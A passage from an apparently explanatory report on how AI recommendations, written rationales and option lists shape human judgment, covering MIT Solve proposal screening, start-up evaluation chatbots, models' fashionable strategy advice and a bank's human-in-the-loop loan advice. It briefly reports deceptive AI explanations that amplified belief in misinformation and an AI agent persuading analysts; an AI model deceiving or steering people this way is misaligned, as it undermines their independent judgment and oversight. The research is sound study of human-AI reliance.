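A cooperative that hired a second firm to check the first might be too reassured when both recommended expansion. Even if each firm did its calculations separately and correctly, an agent could have persuaded both beforehand to measure yield per hectare.

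## Written rationales in the screening of innovation proposals

In the farm experiment, the AI agent both favoured an option and argued for it, so it is unclear how much of its influence came from the argument. An experiment on innovation screening tested the effect of the argument separately. Some evaluators saw only an AI's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, while others also saw a written rationale. The rationale made evaluators more likely to accept rejections, including wrong ones, and did not improve their decisions.

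### Forty-eight health proposals

Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues ran the experiment with MIT Solve, which holds yearly contests for projects with a social purpose and offers up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 real entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each entry was good enough for the next round. Many organisations need this kind of quick first pass. Venture capital firms, for example, consider about 101 opportunities for each deal they close, according to research the paper cites.

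Some of the criteria were objective, so an evaluator could settle them with facts, and others were subjective. If an entry were a phone app that detects anaemia from photos of fingernails, for example, whether a working prototype exists would be an objective question, but whether the idea is original enough would be a matter of opinion.

GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria that failing entries missed. The experiment had three arms: no AI, the recommendation alone (a "black box"), and the recommendation with a rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of the three arms and gave them random entries to screen. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, or about 13 each.

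*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study by the technology firm Okoone, describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but Lane and colleagues classed 72 as experts and the other 156 as community screeners. Experts were people who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, so a financial sponsor could count as an expert while knowing very little about anaemia.

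The researchers scored the decisions by comparing them with those of four human experts. A wrong rejection was an entry that an evaluator rejected but the four experts would have advanced, and a wrong pass was one that an evaluator advanced but the experts would have rejected.

### How often evaluators agreed with GPT-4

Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 in roughly 75% of decisions in each AI arm and 54% without AI. It also says people "accepted" GPT-4's recommendations 67% of the time overall. That figure is close to the average of all three arms, so it seems to include people who never saw a recommendation.

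The recommendations therefore changed about 21 of every 100 decisions. Without AI, evaluators would have disagreed with GPT-4 on 46 of those 100, so seeing its recommendation changed their decision in nearly half of the cases where they would have disagreed (21 / 46 = 0.46). The same calculation gave 72% for the farm analysts, but their agent could argue back and had unusually strong preferences.

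Two earlier accounts also report the change but seem to disagree about its size. In the conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) say that people with AI were 19% more likely to align with it. In a working paper of the same title, Lane and Boussioux (2025) give the increase as 19 percentage points. Okoone's figures suggest that percentage points are correct, since a 19% increase would have raised agreement from 54% to only 64%.

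### More agreement but no better decisions

The newest abstract accompanied Charles Ayoubi's November 2026 talk at TECHNIS, a research group on innovation and intellectual property. Ayoubi is one of Lane's co-authors. According to the abstract, recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow GPT-4's advice to reject an entry, which "substantially" increased wrong rejections. Okoone adds that wrong passes became less common. Neither account gives the error rates.

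Overall agreement was about the same in the two AI arms, so the extra compliance must have been modest or mostly limited to rejections. The following figures are invented and exaggerate the effect to show how it could cancel the benefit of the AI. GPT-4 recommends rejecting 60 entries, 18 of which the four experts would have advanced.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|
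| Followed GPT-4 and rightly rejected | 37 | 38 |
| Followed GPT-4 and wrongly rejected | 8 | 14 |
| Overrode GPT-4 and rightly passed | 10 | 4 |
| Overrode GPT-4 and wrongly passed | 5 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 47 | 42 |

The rationale prevents one wrong pass and causes six wrong rejections. In this example, people who overrode GPT-4 were right two times out of three, so discouraging overrides was likely to do harm. If they had usually been wrong, the same rationale would have improved their decisions. The researchers call correct overrides "productive" and report that the rationales suppressed them.

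The two errors also have different consequences. An entry that wrongly passes the first round is reviewed again in the second, but one that wrongly fails usually is not. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes screening failures as invisible for this reason. If an evaluator rejects the anaemia app and nobody builds it, she never learns that it would have worked.

People may also accept an argument for rejection more readily than one for approval. Okoone reports that the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting an entry also doesn't commit anyone to spending money. *Innovating with Generative AI* adds that people who say they value creativity still tend to associate new ideas with impracticality. The rationale could therefore give an evaluator who feels uneasy about an unusual idea a respectable reason to reject it.

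### What changed between the drafts

| Version | With AI | Effect of the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Evaluators were 9 points more likely to reject an entry | They followed GPT-4 12 points more often on subjective criteria |
| 2025 | Agreement rose by 19 points, and decisions improved in both AI arms | No further improvement, and perhaps more rejections of promising but unconventional entries |
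| 2026 | Decisions improved with the recommendation alone | No improvement over working without AI, and more wrong rejections |

Lane and colleagues' first draft, from August 2024, concentrated on when evaluators followed GPT-4. The later versions say more about whether they should have.

In 2025 the researchers reported that people with rationales made better decisions than people without AI, but in the 2026 abstract they reported that rationales brought no improvement. All three versions describe 228 evaluators and 48 entries, so the difference probably comes from the analysis. The 2026 abstract compares the decisions with an "independent expert benchmark", which the 2025 conference abstract doesn't mention, and a new standard of quality could easily change which group appears to do better.

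It is therefore uncertain whether rationales cancelled the benefit of the recommendations. A significant improvement in one arm but not in another also doesn't prove that the two arms differ. The 2025 and 2026 versions both report that rationales increased compliance without improving quality, which is the safer conclusion.

### Reasons that are hard to check

Lane and colleagues think the rationales gave evaluators reasons to agree with GPT-4 and made them less inclined to check for themselves. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes their description of persuasive text "substituting" for independent verification. The paper also refers to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing account of it.

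The rationale doesn't show how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. GPT-4 produces both by generating likely text, so Lane and colleagues treat the rationale as a plausible story that fits the recommendation.

Suppose GPT-4 rejects the anaemia app because it "resembles existing diagnostic tools and offers limited novelty for low-income settings". The evaluator has a reason she could repeat to a colleague. To check it, she would have to find out which tools exist, how they differ from the app and how much novelty the contest requires, which is most of the work she was already supposed to do to judge originality.

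If this is how rationales influence people, rationales should matter more for subjective criteria than for objective ones. The 2024 draft found this pattern. Adding a rationale made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 on subjective criteria but made little difference on objective ones.

Another possible explanation for that result is that evaluators didn't know what MIT Solve means by an original idea and sensibly deferred to rationales that helped them apply the standard. But if the rationales had taught them the standard, their decisions should have moved closer to those of the four experts, and according to the 2026 account they didn't.

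Some evaluators seem to have used the rationales to check GPT-4. The researchers tracked mouse clicks and found that when GPT-4 rejected an entry on objective grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. A checkable claim may have prompted them to look for the facts, but people who already disagreed with GPT-4 would also have had more reason to click around for evidence.

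An experiment on tasks with known answers supports the general result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to use a table of facts to predict whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67 to 76% of the time. Three quarters of participants also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

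Explanations led participants to follow GPT-4o more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, so they could notice that persuasive explanations were sometimes wrong. But a participant could confirm every fact in an explanation and still not know whether the prediction was right, because knowing how much a student studies, for instance, doesn't show whether he passed.

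Readers may be poor at recognising bad explanations, even deliberately misleading ones. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations strengthened people's belief in false information and could be more persuasive than honest ones.

### Four experts as the standard

On a subjective question, "wrong rejection" means only that an evaluator rejected an entry that the four experts favoured. The experts could have been mistaken or had different tastes from the evaluator.

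Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides, with a coin toss for ties. The panel would then be wrong on about 10% of the 48 entries, or about five. If each expert were right only 70% of the time, the panel would be wrong on about ten.

Random mistakes by the panel affect every arm and shrink the measured differences between arms, so they can't easily explain why rationales look bad. If the panel is wrong on 10% of entries, a true difference of 10 points in accuracy between two arms would appear as about 8 points.

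A lenient panel would be a more serious problem. If the four experts advanced entries that most other specialists would have turned down, any group that rejected more entries would appear to make more wrong rejections. Evaluators with rationales might have been applying a stricter standard correctly. Scoring the decisions against a second panel could test this. Following the entries for several years could also help, though it would reveal little about entries that never got funding.

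The evidence is also narrower than the 3,002 decisions make it look. GPT-4 could lead people to wrongly reject an entry only if it had wrongly recommended rejecting it. If there were eight such entries, the finding about wrong rejections depends on GPT-4's arguments against eight proposals, however many people read each argument, and a different eight might have given a different result.

### Whether knowledge protects people

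In the first draft, the AI had much the same effects on experts and community screeners. Léonard Boussioux said in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined GPT-4's suggestions more critically, but that this scrutiny usually led them to agree. It also kept the AI from speeding up the reviews.

An affiliation with MIT Solve is a weak measure of expertise, so this doesn't prove that expertise is useless. But Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found experts and novices equally susceptible. Their experiment, with 290 participants, compared a system that recommends an answer with one that helps people examine hypotheses. Overall performance was the same, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, and their errors shifted from one type to another.

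In innovation screening, an evaluator who used to need three serious doubts before rejecting an entry might now reject it after one. She would wrongly pass fewer entries and wrongly reject more, so a manager who tracked only her accuracy might see no change.

Medical knowledge seems to have given better protection in a dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, where explanations raised lay people's confidence in wrong answers but clinicians resisted them. Digital Health Insights, writing about the study, warns that readers may treat the mere presence of a plausible explanation as evidence that it is correct. A doctor can check an explanation against what she knows about skin disease, but a lay reader has little to judge it by except how sensible it sounds. Doctors and lay people also differ in other ways, such as how used they are to questioning a diagnosis, so the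 comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

### When the reasons match the reader's values

A rationale may also appeal to someone because it reflects what she cares about. Participants in a study by Park and colleagues most often chose the adviser that matched their values but not their decision. They chose it about 10 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched only their decision, and about 8 points more often than the one that matched both. Park and colleagues give the example of a parent deciding whether to accept a promotion. If she puts family first, the adviser that matches only her values would recommend taking the job because the extra income would support her children.

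An evaluator who wants to help poor patients might similarly be drawn to the argument that the anaemia app should be rejected because it would divert money from them. The argument reflects her concern, so she may not check whether it is true.

This is only indirect evidence, since nobody had to follow the advice. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire about values. A devoted parent, for example, might have wanted the promotion, so the adviser who recommended the "opposite" would have agreed with her.

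Participants were less drawn to shared reasons when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted by about 13 points from the adviser that matched only their reasons towards the one that matched both. Refusals to use any of the advisers also rose, from 12% when the task was consultation to 38% when the adviser would act for them.

### Loan officers who didn't want to know

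Evaluators at MIT Solve had no choice about seeing the rationale, but Alex Chan of Harvard Business School studied what happens when people can decline an explanation. According to the abstract in Market Design's *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender.

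Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reports that they often chose not to learn why the AI rated one applicant riskier than another, even though the explanation could have shown whether race or gender had affected the prediction. They skipped explanations more often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

Their choice makes sense if they already expected to follow the prediction. Suppose the AI estimates a 12% risk of default for one applicant and 5% for another. A loan officer with a repayment bonus wants to approve the second. If she reads the explanation and finds that the first applicant's race raised the estimate, she has to give up part of her expected bonus or knowingly go along with discrimination. If she doesn't read it, she can follow the AI and feel less guilty.

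In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who received money and feedback for correct answers rejected more wrong advice. Chan found that financial incentives can also discourage scrutiny when they reward something the explanation would put at risk.

Chan argues that companies can't leave the use of explanations entirely to individuals who gain from ignoring them. But the MIT Solve experiment suggests that showing everyone a rationale is not enough. The explanations in Chan's study could also expose a fault in the AI's prediction, whereas GPT-4's rationales gave reasons for its recommendation.

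### When an explanation helps

An explanation is most likely to improve a decision when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Examining the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer. Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher interviewed for the article, says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

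The rule for when a check is worth making, from the discussion of the reasoning puzzles, shows why this matters. Suppose an evaluator would give up two hours of her time to avoid wrongly rejecting a good entry, and she thinks GPT-4 has a 25% chance of being wrong. A full review takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors. It is worth

0.25 × 0.80 × 120 minutes = 24 minutes

so she should do it. Now GPT-4 adds a fluent rationale, and she lowers her estimate of its error rate to 5%. The review seems worth only about 5 minutes, and she skips it, although GPT-4 is no more accurate than before.

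A different rationale could keep her checking. If it includes the claim that the budget on page 7 has no money for staff after the first year, she can check that in one minute. Even if this check finds only half the errors, it is worth 3 minutes at her new estimate (0.05 × 0.50 × 120). So a rationale can make checking faster, but it can also just make checking seem less necessary.

The reader must also know enough to carry out the check. A specialist in blood disorders could quickly assess the short claim "Photos of fingernails cannot measure haemoglobin reliably", but a financial sponsor would have to find a specialist or accept GPT-4's claim without checking it.

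Researchers can easily overstate the case against AI explanations, as a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues shows. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares two versions of their paper. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The first version reported a "persuasion paradox", but the revision of August 2026 reports that differences between the types of support were not statistically significant (p = .055) and concludes that no single type works for every task.

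Lane and colleagues don't recommend hiding all explanations. Okoone reports that they suggest testing other designs, including rationales that argue both for and against an entry, and expect explanations to be more useful where caution matters most, as in fraud detection. A wrongly flagged payment is usually checked again, so a rationale that makes people too suspicious would do less harm there than in a contest where rejected entries aren't reconsidered.

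Even when a rationale is easy to check, the evaluator has to check whether the recommendation is right as well as whether the stated reason is true. She may turn to page 7, find that the budget does run out after a year, and reject the app with more confidence than before. But if the four experts routinely advance early projects with short budgets, GPT-4's recommendation was wrong even though its statement about the budget was true. To discover that, she would need to ask what a first-round entry has to show, which the rationale gave her no reason to do.

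## AI-supplied framings and options in start-up evaluation

MIT Solve gave its evaluators a list of criteria, and BCG's consultants had three brands to choose from, so in both experiments someone else had already done the early steps of the decision. A consultant with a new client usually has to identify the problem, the relevant facts and the client's options herself, unless she lets an AI do it.

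Strategy researchers study these early steps through mental representations, which are people's simplified pictures of a situation, made up of the factors they consider and the links they see between them. For example, two people evaluating the furniture retailer's expansion might both consider high rents but draw opposite conclusions, because one links high rents to the danger of being stuck in long leases and the other links them to busy streets and better sales.

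### Two crowdfunding pitches

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in *Strategy Science*, tested how a chatbot and a time limit changed people's mental representations of two start-ups, and whether people became better at predicting which one would succeed.

The 348 participants came from an online panel, and all had held a job with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched two pitch videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, one for Vitaloop, a water bottle with a filter, and one for Tidee, a charging and storage unit for power sockets. Participants listed the pros and cons of each start-up as an investor might see them, then picked the one they expected to do better. Vitaloop had raised its money, delivered on time and gone on sale elsewhere, while Tidee had done none of these.

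The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some a limit of three minutes per start-up, including time spent watching the video. The chatbot had transcripts of the pitches but no information about how the start-ups had fared.

To measure the representations, the researchers sorted every pro and con into one of ten categories, such as value to the customer, costs, funding and industry structure. They then calculated three figures:

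- Breadth is the number of categories a person covered, up to ten for each start-up.
- Depth is the average number of points per category. Two points about customers and one about costs give a breadth of 2 and a depth of 1.5.
- Consensus is how close a person's categories were to the average for all participants. It is a negative number, and values nearer zero mean closer to the average.

None of these figures measures the links participants drew between factors. A participant who copied "replacement filters bring repeat sales" would score the same as one who worked out how those sales could pay for the marketing.

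### Broader lists, but not clearly better predictions

| | No AI, no limit | AI, no limit | No AI, time limit | AI, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Consensus | −1.01 | −2.00 | −0.87 | −1.23 |
| Share of points on non-consumer factors | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Picked the right start-up | 62.1% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 64.8% |

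With unlimited time, people with the chatbot covered more than twice as many categories as people without it. They also wrote more about non-consumer factors, such as costs, competitors and funding, which people tend to overlook when they judge a start-up. A time limit removed most of the extra breadth.

The researchers had partly built this result into the chatbot. They instructed it to answer requests for pros and cons with ten of each, one for each of the ten categories used to measure breadth. A participant who copied everything for both start-ups would score a breadth of 20 and a depth of 2. So the chatbot worked partly as a checklist, and a printed list of the ten categories might have had a similar effect.

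The researchers measured consensus by comparing everyone with a single average, so the fall in consensus doesn't show that the chatbot made people's thinking more varied. Suppose six people without a chatbot mention only customers, and four people with one all mention customers, costs and funding. The average number of mentions per person is then 1 for customers, 0.4 for costs and 0.4 for funding. Each person without the chatbot differs from this average by a total of 0.8, and each person with it differs by 1.2. The chatbot users therefore have lower consensus, although their four lists are identical.

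People who had the chatbot felt less strongly that the lists and the decision were their own. They reported more information overload, remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves, and felt more rushed even when they had no time limit.

### What the null result leaves open

Neither the chatbot nor the time limit significantly changed how often people picked the right start-up. This doesn't show that they made no difference. For people with unlimited time, the gain from the chatbot was 3.8 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

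1.96 × √(0.621 × 0.379 / 87 + 0.659 × 0.341 / 85) = 0.14

or 14 points. The chatbot could have made these people 11 points worse or 18 points better. Averaging the results with and without the time limit gives a gain of 7 points, with a range from 3 points worse to 17 points better. A loss as large as the 19 points in BCG's Kleding case is therefore very unlikely here, but a gain of 10 points, which an investor would be glad to have, is entirely possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 7 points, the researchers would have needed about 750 people with the chatbot and 750 without.

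The estimated effect of the time limit is a loss of 4 points, but it could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 to a gain of 6.

Everyone judged the same two start-ups, a problem that more participants would not solve. If the chatbot tends to make practical outdoor products sound promising, it will help people choose Vitaloop but mislead them on a pair in which the outdoor product failed. The researchers also tested a second pair, a milk frother that succeeded and an electric wagon that didn't. For that pair, the chatbot significantly improved predictions under the time limit.

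The researchers also excluded 37% of the people who had both the chatbot and the time limit, compared with less than 8% in each of the other groups, so the results may leave out those who coped worst. With everyone included, 61% of people with the chatbot and 54% of those without it picked correctly under the time limit, but the difference is still not significant.

The experiment casts doubt on the idea that considering more factors automatically improves predictions. Breadth more than doubled for people with unlimited time, but across all participants it had almost no correlation with picking the right start-up (0.07).

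### The strategies that models favour

The chatbot in this experiment had instructions to cover ten categories. In ordinary use, the model's own tendencies have more influence on which options appear. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina studied those tendencies and reported the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They coined "trendslop" for advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's situation.

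They asked seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two strategies in 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. A summary by the University of Duisburg-Essen, *AI Strategy Consulting*, lists the seven choices:

| Choice | What the models favoured |
|---|---|
| Distinctive products or standard ones at low cost | Distinctive products, in almost all models |
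| Using AI to support workers or to replace them | Supporting workers, nearly always |
| Long term or short term | Long term |
| Exploring new business or exploiting existing strengths | Differed between models |
| Collaboration or competition | Not stated |
| Central or local control | Not stated |
| Radical or incremental change | Not stated |

According to the summary, models consistently favoured one side on most of the seven choices, but neither account gives percentages, so "nearly always" could mean 85% of the time or 99%. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change the preference, and describing the company in detail reduced it only modestly. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended doing both.

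A lopsided answer isn't necessarily bad. Most companies probably should think about the long term, and that may be a reasonable default when a model has little information about a company. It is more worrying that the recommendations change so little with context. A long-term strategy is unlikely to be right for a company that will run out of cash in six weeks, and a model that recommends one anyway is giving advice that doesn't reflect the company's situation.

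Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to their training texts, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. This is plausible, but the models' answers alone can't establish it. Researchers could test it by asking about "the lowest prices in town" instead of "commoditization" and seeing whether the preference weakens.

Standard advice can also help people. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes a test in which Cody Collier asked 65 models everyday questions. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund. The test is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, found that private investors who started using an AI assistant moved towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. This reduced the expected return they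 lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

A start-up's plan to stand out from competitors loses its value if they all get the same suggestion for how to do it. An index fund, by contrast, suits most savers and works about as well if their neighbours own one too.

Models disagree on some questions, such as whether to explore or exploit. INSEAD Knowledge described a study of eight models, which found that each had its own tendencies when advising on ethical dilemmas at work. Asking several models may therefore reveal real disagreements on some questions, but on others the models may all share the same bias.

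### Three options and a missing fourth

Tom never considered buying the local chain because the AI hadn't listed that option. Another invented case shows how harmful such an omission can be. A gym chain is losing members to a cheaper rival, and its manager asks an AI what to do. The AI suggests the first three options below.

| Option | Extra profit per year |
|---|---|
| Premium classes | €300,000 |
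| A coaching app for the trainers to use | €200,000 |
| A partnership with local physiotherapists | €100,000 |
| Unstaffed gyms at a much lower fee | €700,000 |

The manager spends a week on the three suggestions, estimates each profit correctly and chooses premium classes, which would earn €300,000 a year. Picking one of the three at random would have earned €200,000 on average, so her analysis added €100,000 a year. But the missing option would have earned €400,000 more than her choice.

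A director who checked every number in her report would find no mistakes and would discover the problem only by asking what else the gyms could do.

All three suggestions fit the preferences that Romasanta and colleagues describe. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary recommends asking the model for strong arguments for the less fashionable side. This could work here if the manager realises that low prices are the less fashionable side and that her list doesn't include a low-price option.

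### Business students with a ready-made answer

*Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark on what can happen when people get a complete answer to a question they were supposed to frame themselves. The 141 participants, almost all students, received a case about motivating staff in a company. The questions were deliberately open, so participants had to decide what the problem was and how to approach it. They had 22 minutes for each question, and everyone answered the first without AI. For the second, some had GPT-4 and the rest could search the internet but not use a chatbot.

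The researchers divided students by their first score, counting 5 out of 10 or less as weak. These are the average scores on the second question:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger students | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weaker students | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The gap between stronger and weaker students almost disappeared. Bergenholtz and colleagues conclude that the chatbot raised weaker students' performance and lowered that of stronger ones, but the evidence that it hurt stronger students is weak. Stronger students with the chatbot did score lower on the second question than on the first, but people selected for a high score tend to do worse next time anyway. Comparing them with stronger students who had no chatbot is fairer, and the difference between those two groups was only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way.

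The average benefit is uncertain too. The researchers assigned the chatbot to whole sessions instead of individuals, and the chatbot group scored a full point higher on the first question, before anyone had used the chatbot. The estimated advantage from the chatbot is 0.8 points after adjusting for first scores, but only 0.2 when comparing how much each group's average changed.

Interviews with 18 of the students who had the chatbot suggest why the scores converged. Weaker students said they had struggled to start the first question and were relieved to get a structure and something to say. Stronger students had planned to develop their own ideas alongside the chatbot's, but it produced a long, finished answer that they had no time to evaluate. Many copied it, and one described the result as "basically, 99% ChatGPT". The researchers call this "cognitive load inversion", meaning that the chatbot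 reduced mental effort for weaker students and increased it for stronger ones.

A simpler explanation for much of the result may be that students who copy from the same source all get roughly the grade its answers would earn, which here seems to have been about 5.5. The AI also had little information about the case, because students could not paste the transcript into the chat and half had prompts averaging 15 words or fewer. Many therefore probably received general advice about motivating teams.

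The pattern may not hold for people who have more time or know their problem better. Bergenholtz and colleagues cite a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI helped the stronger ones and hurt the weaker. The stronger entrepreneurs asked narrow questions about things they could act on, while the weaker ones asked vague questions and got advice they couldn't use.

### How AI can widen the choice

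Most people start with an incomplete list of options. Start-up evaluators without a chatbot covered about 4 of 20 possible categories, even with unlimited time, and only a sixth of their points concerned non-consumer factors. An AI that adds costs and competitors to such a list improves it, whether or not the person then predicts better. Despite their criticisms, Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to generate alternatives and find blind spots.

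People can also set up an AI to look for unfamiliar options. Zoe Scaman, a strategist interviewed for Digiday's *Marketing strategists search for a solution to AI’s all-too predictable outputs*, built a chatbot from the writings of the science-fiction author Ursula K. Le Guin to push her ideas in different directions. This is one person's account, and simply asking for something unusual may not be enough. In Collier's test, models told to avoid the obvious answer all gave the same second answer. Specific detail about the person's situation did change their answers. That seems to conflict with the trendslop study, where context had only a modest effect, though a detail such as "our lease ends in March" may help more than a label such as "start-up".

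An AI can give each person more options while leaving a group with fewer. Suppose a client has 12 sensible options, and three advisers each think of 4 at random. Together they will cover

12 × (1 − (8/12)³) = 8.4

options on average. If all three instead use an AI that lists the same 6, each adviser has two more options than before, but the group has only 6. This is the same kind of loss as in BCG's shoe task, where consultants with GPT-4 had better ideas individually but less varied ones as a group.

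If the advisers keep their own 4 options and add the AI's 6, they cover about 10 of the 12, more than with either set alone. But this assumes that they still come up with their own options. The stronger students at Aarhus had intended to come up with their own answers, but many of them handed in the chatbot's.

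## What human final confirmation secures

A person usually has to approve the result before it reaches a client or customer, whoever wrote the options and the reasons. Companies and lawmakers expect this approval to serve many purposes, from catching errors to providing someone to blame, but it serves some much better than others.

### A banker with the final say

Most of the experiments so far followed the person who used the AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks that followed both the advisers who used the AI and the customers they advised.

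The bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans to strangers. The researchers trained an AI on about 1.06 million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. The AI used seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and occupation, and correctly predicted the outcome of about 73% of loans outside its training data.

In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans, using the same seven facts. For each loan, they rated the risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. They then saw the AI's risk rating and gave their final rating and recommendation. The researchers withheld the AI's own recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating instead of approving a verdict. They picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

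These bankers were in a much better position than Tom, because they had judged each loan first and the AI gave its rating without arguing for it.

### What the bankers added to the advice

Before the bankers saw the AI's ratings, their recommendations matched the AI's in about 58% of the 270 judgments, compared with 70% afterwards. The AI therefore had some influence, but the bankers still disagreed with it in 30% of cases.

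These departures didn't make the advice better. The bankers' final recommendations were on average 3 points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The plausible range runs from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better.

There were only two possible recommendations, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If they disagreed on 30 loans out of 100 and the banker was right on *x* of those, then

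x − (30 − x) = −3, so x = 13.5

The bankers were right in slightly less than half of the disagreements, about as often as a coin toss would have been.

One likely reason is that the bankers knew nothing the AI didn't. In a branch, a banker might have heard that a borrower's employer is about to close, but in the experiment, bankers had only the same seven facts as the AI and spent about a minute on each loan. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether experience alone improves on the AI's assessment of those facts, but not of what bankers can add when they have information of their own.

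For the customers, the researchers chose ten loans and used the bankers' most common final advice on each. It differed from the AI's recommendation on two, both for home renovations:

| | Care worker | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | €5,000 at 20% interest | €30,000 at 16% interest |
| Income | €25,000 | €97,200 |
| AI's advice | Invest | Don't invest |
| Bankers' advice | Don't invest | Invest |
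| What happened | Repaid | Repaid |

The bankers corrected one mistake and introduced another, so both sets of advice were right on seven loans out of ten.

### What her presence added to its acceptance

The customers' half of the experiment took place at the same two branches that autumn. For each of the ten loans, each customer had €100 to invest or keep, and decided first without advice and then again with it. A lottery picked at least a tenth of the customers to receive the real outcome of one decision. The researchers told customers, at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI and had the final say, or from a banker. The advice was the same in the last two cases, but the last description left out the AI. The researchers analysed the decisions of 130 people.

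On four of the loans, the AI's advice and the bankers' were identical, which gives the cleanest comparison.

| Decisions that matched the advice | AI alone | Banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before customers saw it | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| After customers saw it | 68.3% | 79.2% |

Customers who got the advice from an AI ended up no closer to it on average, while those who got the same advice from a banker with an AI moved 14 points towards it. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in customers and advice, Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement made people 15.5 points more likely to follow the advice. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the effect for safer loans could have been due to chance.

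Customers who thought a banker had worked alone followed the advice about as much as those who knew about the AI. They seem to have responded to the banker, and there's no sign that they expected the banker and the AI together to do better than either alone.

However, the descriptions of the advisers differed slightly. Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's pay gave her no incentive to mislead them, but the AI group got no such assurance. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in which everyone received the same advice with the same stated accuracy. Among the 87 people analyzed, the banker's involvement still raised agreement, but only by about 7 points.

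The online participants didn't expect bankers to be especially accurate. Their average guess was below the 70% that the researchers later gave as the adviser's accuracy. But among participants who felt unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement increased "emotional trust", a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser, even though it didn't make them think the advice was more likely to be right. People with more emotional trust followed the advice more.

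It is less clear whether this helped the customers. Yang and colleagues report that customers with a banker in the loop had payoffs 45% higher after the advice than customers with the AI alone. That figure is based on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives enormous weight to avoiding a total loss. In euros, the average payoff across all three groups was €115 per loan before the advice and €111 after it. By the published loan terms, someone who invested in all ten loans would have averaged about €112, and someone who followed the bankers' advice exactly would have averaged €111, but with one total loss instead of three. The banker probably saved some customers from losing everything on a loan, but the experiment doesn't show that she made them richer overall.

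A banker's involvement would also make people more likely to follow bad advice. Suppose it leads them to follow advice in 15 more decisions out of 100, and the increase is equally likely whether the advice is right or wrong. If the advice is right 70% of the time, about 10 of those decisions change from wrong to right and about 5 from right to wrong. If it is right only 40% of the time, 6 improve and 9 get worse.

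### When a credit score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a bank employee signs every loan refusal, the refusals might seem to fall outside this rule because a person formally made them, even if a score determined the outcome.

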